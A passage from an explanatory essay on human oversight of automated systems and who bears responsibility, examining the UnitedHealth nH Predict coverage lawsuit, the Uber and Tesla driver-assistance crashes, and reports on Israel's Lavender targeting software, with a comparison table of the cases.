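In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that two survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told customers in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. The judge reasoned that he could examine whether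 the company had kept this promise without ruling on Medicare's rules.

The claim that a human decides has therefore become a contract term, and customers are suing over whether it was true. They allege that nH Predict replaced the physicians. UnitedHealth replies that physicians made every denial and used Medicare's criteria. Former staff's accounts suggest a possibility between the two, that physicians signed every denial but nH Predict's estimate and the targets largely determined which denials they signed. The court has not said whether such a decision would satisfy the contract.

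The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It can withhold the algorithm's data, rules and source code, which will make it hard to test how accurate the estimates were. The court considered accuracy irrelevant to the contract claims, which are about whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that physicians would decide.

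The order leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, and the case is still far from trial. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of the whole class, and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

The plaintiffs also say that customers overpaid for insurance because they expected a review that they did not receive. In August, UnitedHealth Group filed *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), seeking to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that the company could have raised this defence years earlier.

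Under this theory of harm, customers pay for a human decision and are harmed if they don't get one, even if the outcome would have been the same. A customer could still say that she bought a physician's judgment and received a computer's, even if UnitedHealth was right to end her care. Susienka's dignity argument has a similar structure, although she was concerned with respect rather than premiums.

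Rules that took effect in January 2024 address the problem more directly. Medicare's regulator told STAT that a private plan may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end payment based on that prediction alone. It said a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. Like California's SB 1120, the rules require attention to the individual's circumstances, but an insurer could comply with either on paper without giving that attention.

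### Two drivers who supervised a machine

In the next two cases, both crashes, people supervised machines that acted without waiting for their decision. Unlike cases of AI advice, these show what happens to responsibility when a person's only task is to intervene.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system and employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

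The operator could have done almost nothing in that last second, but the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had the kind of control that matters for blame because she could have looked up earlier.

The investigators also found that Uber had made her job harder than necessary. Its software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were switched off while Uber's system drove, according to METRO Magazine. Uber had stopped sending two people in each car, and managers seldom checked the camera footage of its operators.

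The contributing causes listed in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

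Only Vasquez, the safety driver, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

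Vasquez is often cited as an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but she fits it only partly. She was at fault, so the blame was not simply misplaced. Her case resembles a crumple zone because she alone was convicted, even though investigators had found serious failings by the company that designed her job. Prosecutors had an obvious reason to treat her and the company differently, because it is easier to prove that one person looked away than that a series of corporate decisions amounted to a crime.

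A Florida jury divided responsibility more widely. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, engaged. He bent to pick up a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

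McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that Autopilot was never a substitute for an attentive driver, CBT News reports. It also pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury assigned McGee 67 per cent of the fault and Tesla 33 per cent, so it did not accept that the driver's responsibility relieved the manufacturer of its own.

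The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury agreed with both points. Both concern the conditions under which a person supervises a machine, and a company that knows people stop paying attention cannot easily rely on their attention as its main safeguard.

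The jury valued the losses at $129 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's one-third share of the fault made it liable for about $42.6 million of that. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which the division of fault did not reduce, for a total of about $243 million. Under the new European product liability rules, by contrast, a driver's carelessness would not reduce what a manufacturer owed to an injured bystander.

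Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was expected to appeal. The outcome also depended on who was suing. According to Marquette's commentary, if McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries, he would have recovered nothing in most American states under the same division of fault.

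Vasquez faced a criminal charge, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the Florida jury heard a civil claim. Uber settled, so no jury divided the fault between the company and its operator. The two cases therefore do not show that the law became harder on manufacturers between 2018 and 2025.

### AI systems that propose military targets

In military targeting, software again gives advice. It proposes a target, and a person must approve it before an attack. The best-known allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

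Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said nobody required them to examine the underlying intelligence or the reasons for the machine's choice, and that their superiors constantly pressed them for more targets. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

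If these accounts are accurate, the officers' approval was close to a formality. A check on a person's sex can catch a mistake only when the machine has marked a woman. It cannot distinguish a militant from a male relative or neighbour, or from a man with the same name. An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and the check would probably miss most of them.

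The Israel Defense Forces rejected this description. They said they do not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

The two sides disagree about what the software does, but their accounts of human review could both be partly true. An army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure carry out a very short one. Similarly, naviHealth says it trains physicians to read every document, while a supervisor admits that one physician may not. Records of what each officer opened, and for how long, would help settle the matter. Outsiders have not seen them, so the claims about review time rest on the testimony of anonymous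 officers, which the army disputes.

American officials also emphasise human control. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped identify targets for recent air strikes in the Middle East. She said a person checks the result of every step involving AI. Defense Department policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither statement specifies how long a check should take or what the person must look at, so neither would rule out a 20-second review.

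The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the laws of war, holds that legal obligations in combat, and accountability for them, cannot be transferred to a machine. The guidance designers use similar wording when they claim that "responsibilities cannot be shifted", but they present this as something their design already ensures, while the ICRC is telling armed forces what they are obliged to do. The ICRC has also warned that relying too heavily on the output of algorithms can lead to worse decisions and greater danger to civilians.

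The law of armed conflict supports the wider view of responsibility. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. A commander who sets a pace that makes verification impossible may therefore breach this duty, even if a junior officer gives the approval. This rule is better than one that holds only the last approver responsible, provided that someone investigates the commander.

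Neither Abraham's report nor the army's replies name anyone disciplined or tried over a target that Lavender proposed. In another case, in April 2024, the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders within days of drone strikes that killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. In its published findings, the army blamed mistaken identification and breaches of procedure, and did not mention AI. The aid workers belonged to an international organisation, and several governments demanded an explanation. A family in Gaza may not even be able to find out whether software proposed the attack that harmed them, and without knowing that, they cannot ask anyone to account for the software's part in it.

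The table sets the cases side by side. The two crashes are there for contrast, because nobody had to approve what the cars did.

| Case | Who formally decided | What that person could see | Time and incentives | Who answered for the harm | What remains alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Walter, 2019 | Her insurer, after a naviHealth physician's assessment | The 16.6-day estimate; how much of her file the physician read is unknown | Review time unknown; the reported staff targets came later | The insurer, after a judge ruled against it | Whether the physician would have decided differently without the estimate |
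| Patients in the Lokken lawsuit | Physician medical directors, according to UnitedHealth | Patients' clinical records; the company denies that directors relied on the estimate | Physicians' time unknown; coordinators had targets of 3 per cent, then 1 per cent | Nobody yet in this lawsuit | That nH Predict took the physicians' place |
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | Nobody approved the car's actions; an operator supervised | The road, if she had looked up | 5.6 seconds from the software's first detection; a monotonous job with little oversight | The operator, by a criminal conviction; Uber settled with family members and faced no charge | Little about the crash itself; how far the company shared the blame was never tried |
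| Benavides v. Tesla, crash in 2019 | Nobody approved the car's actions; the driver supervised | The road, if he had looked up | He was reaching for a phone and relying on Autopilot | The driver, by a settlement; Tesla, by a verdict of about $243 million | Tesla denies that the car was defective |
| Lavender, reported in 2024 | Israeli officers | The system's output; officers say nobody required them to check the intelligence behind it | About 20 seconds per person and pressure for more targets, according to officers | Nobody named in the report or the army's replies | The review time, the error rate and what the software does |
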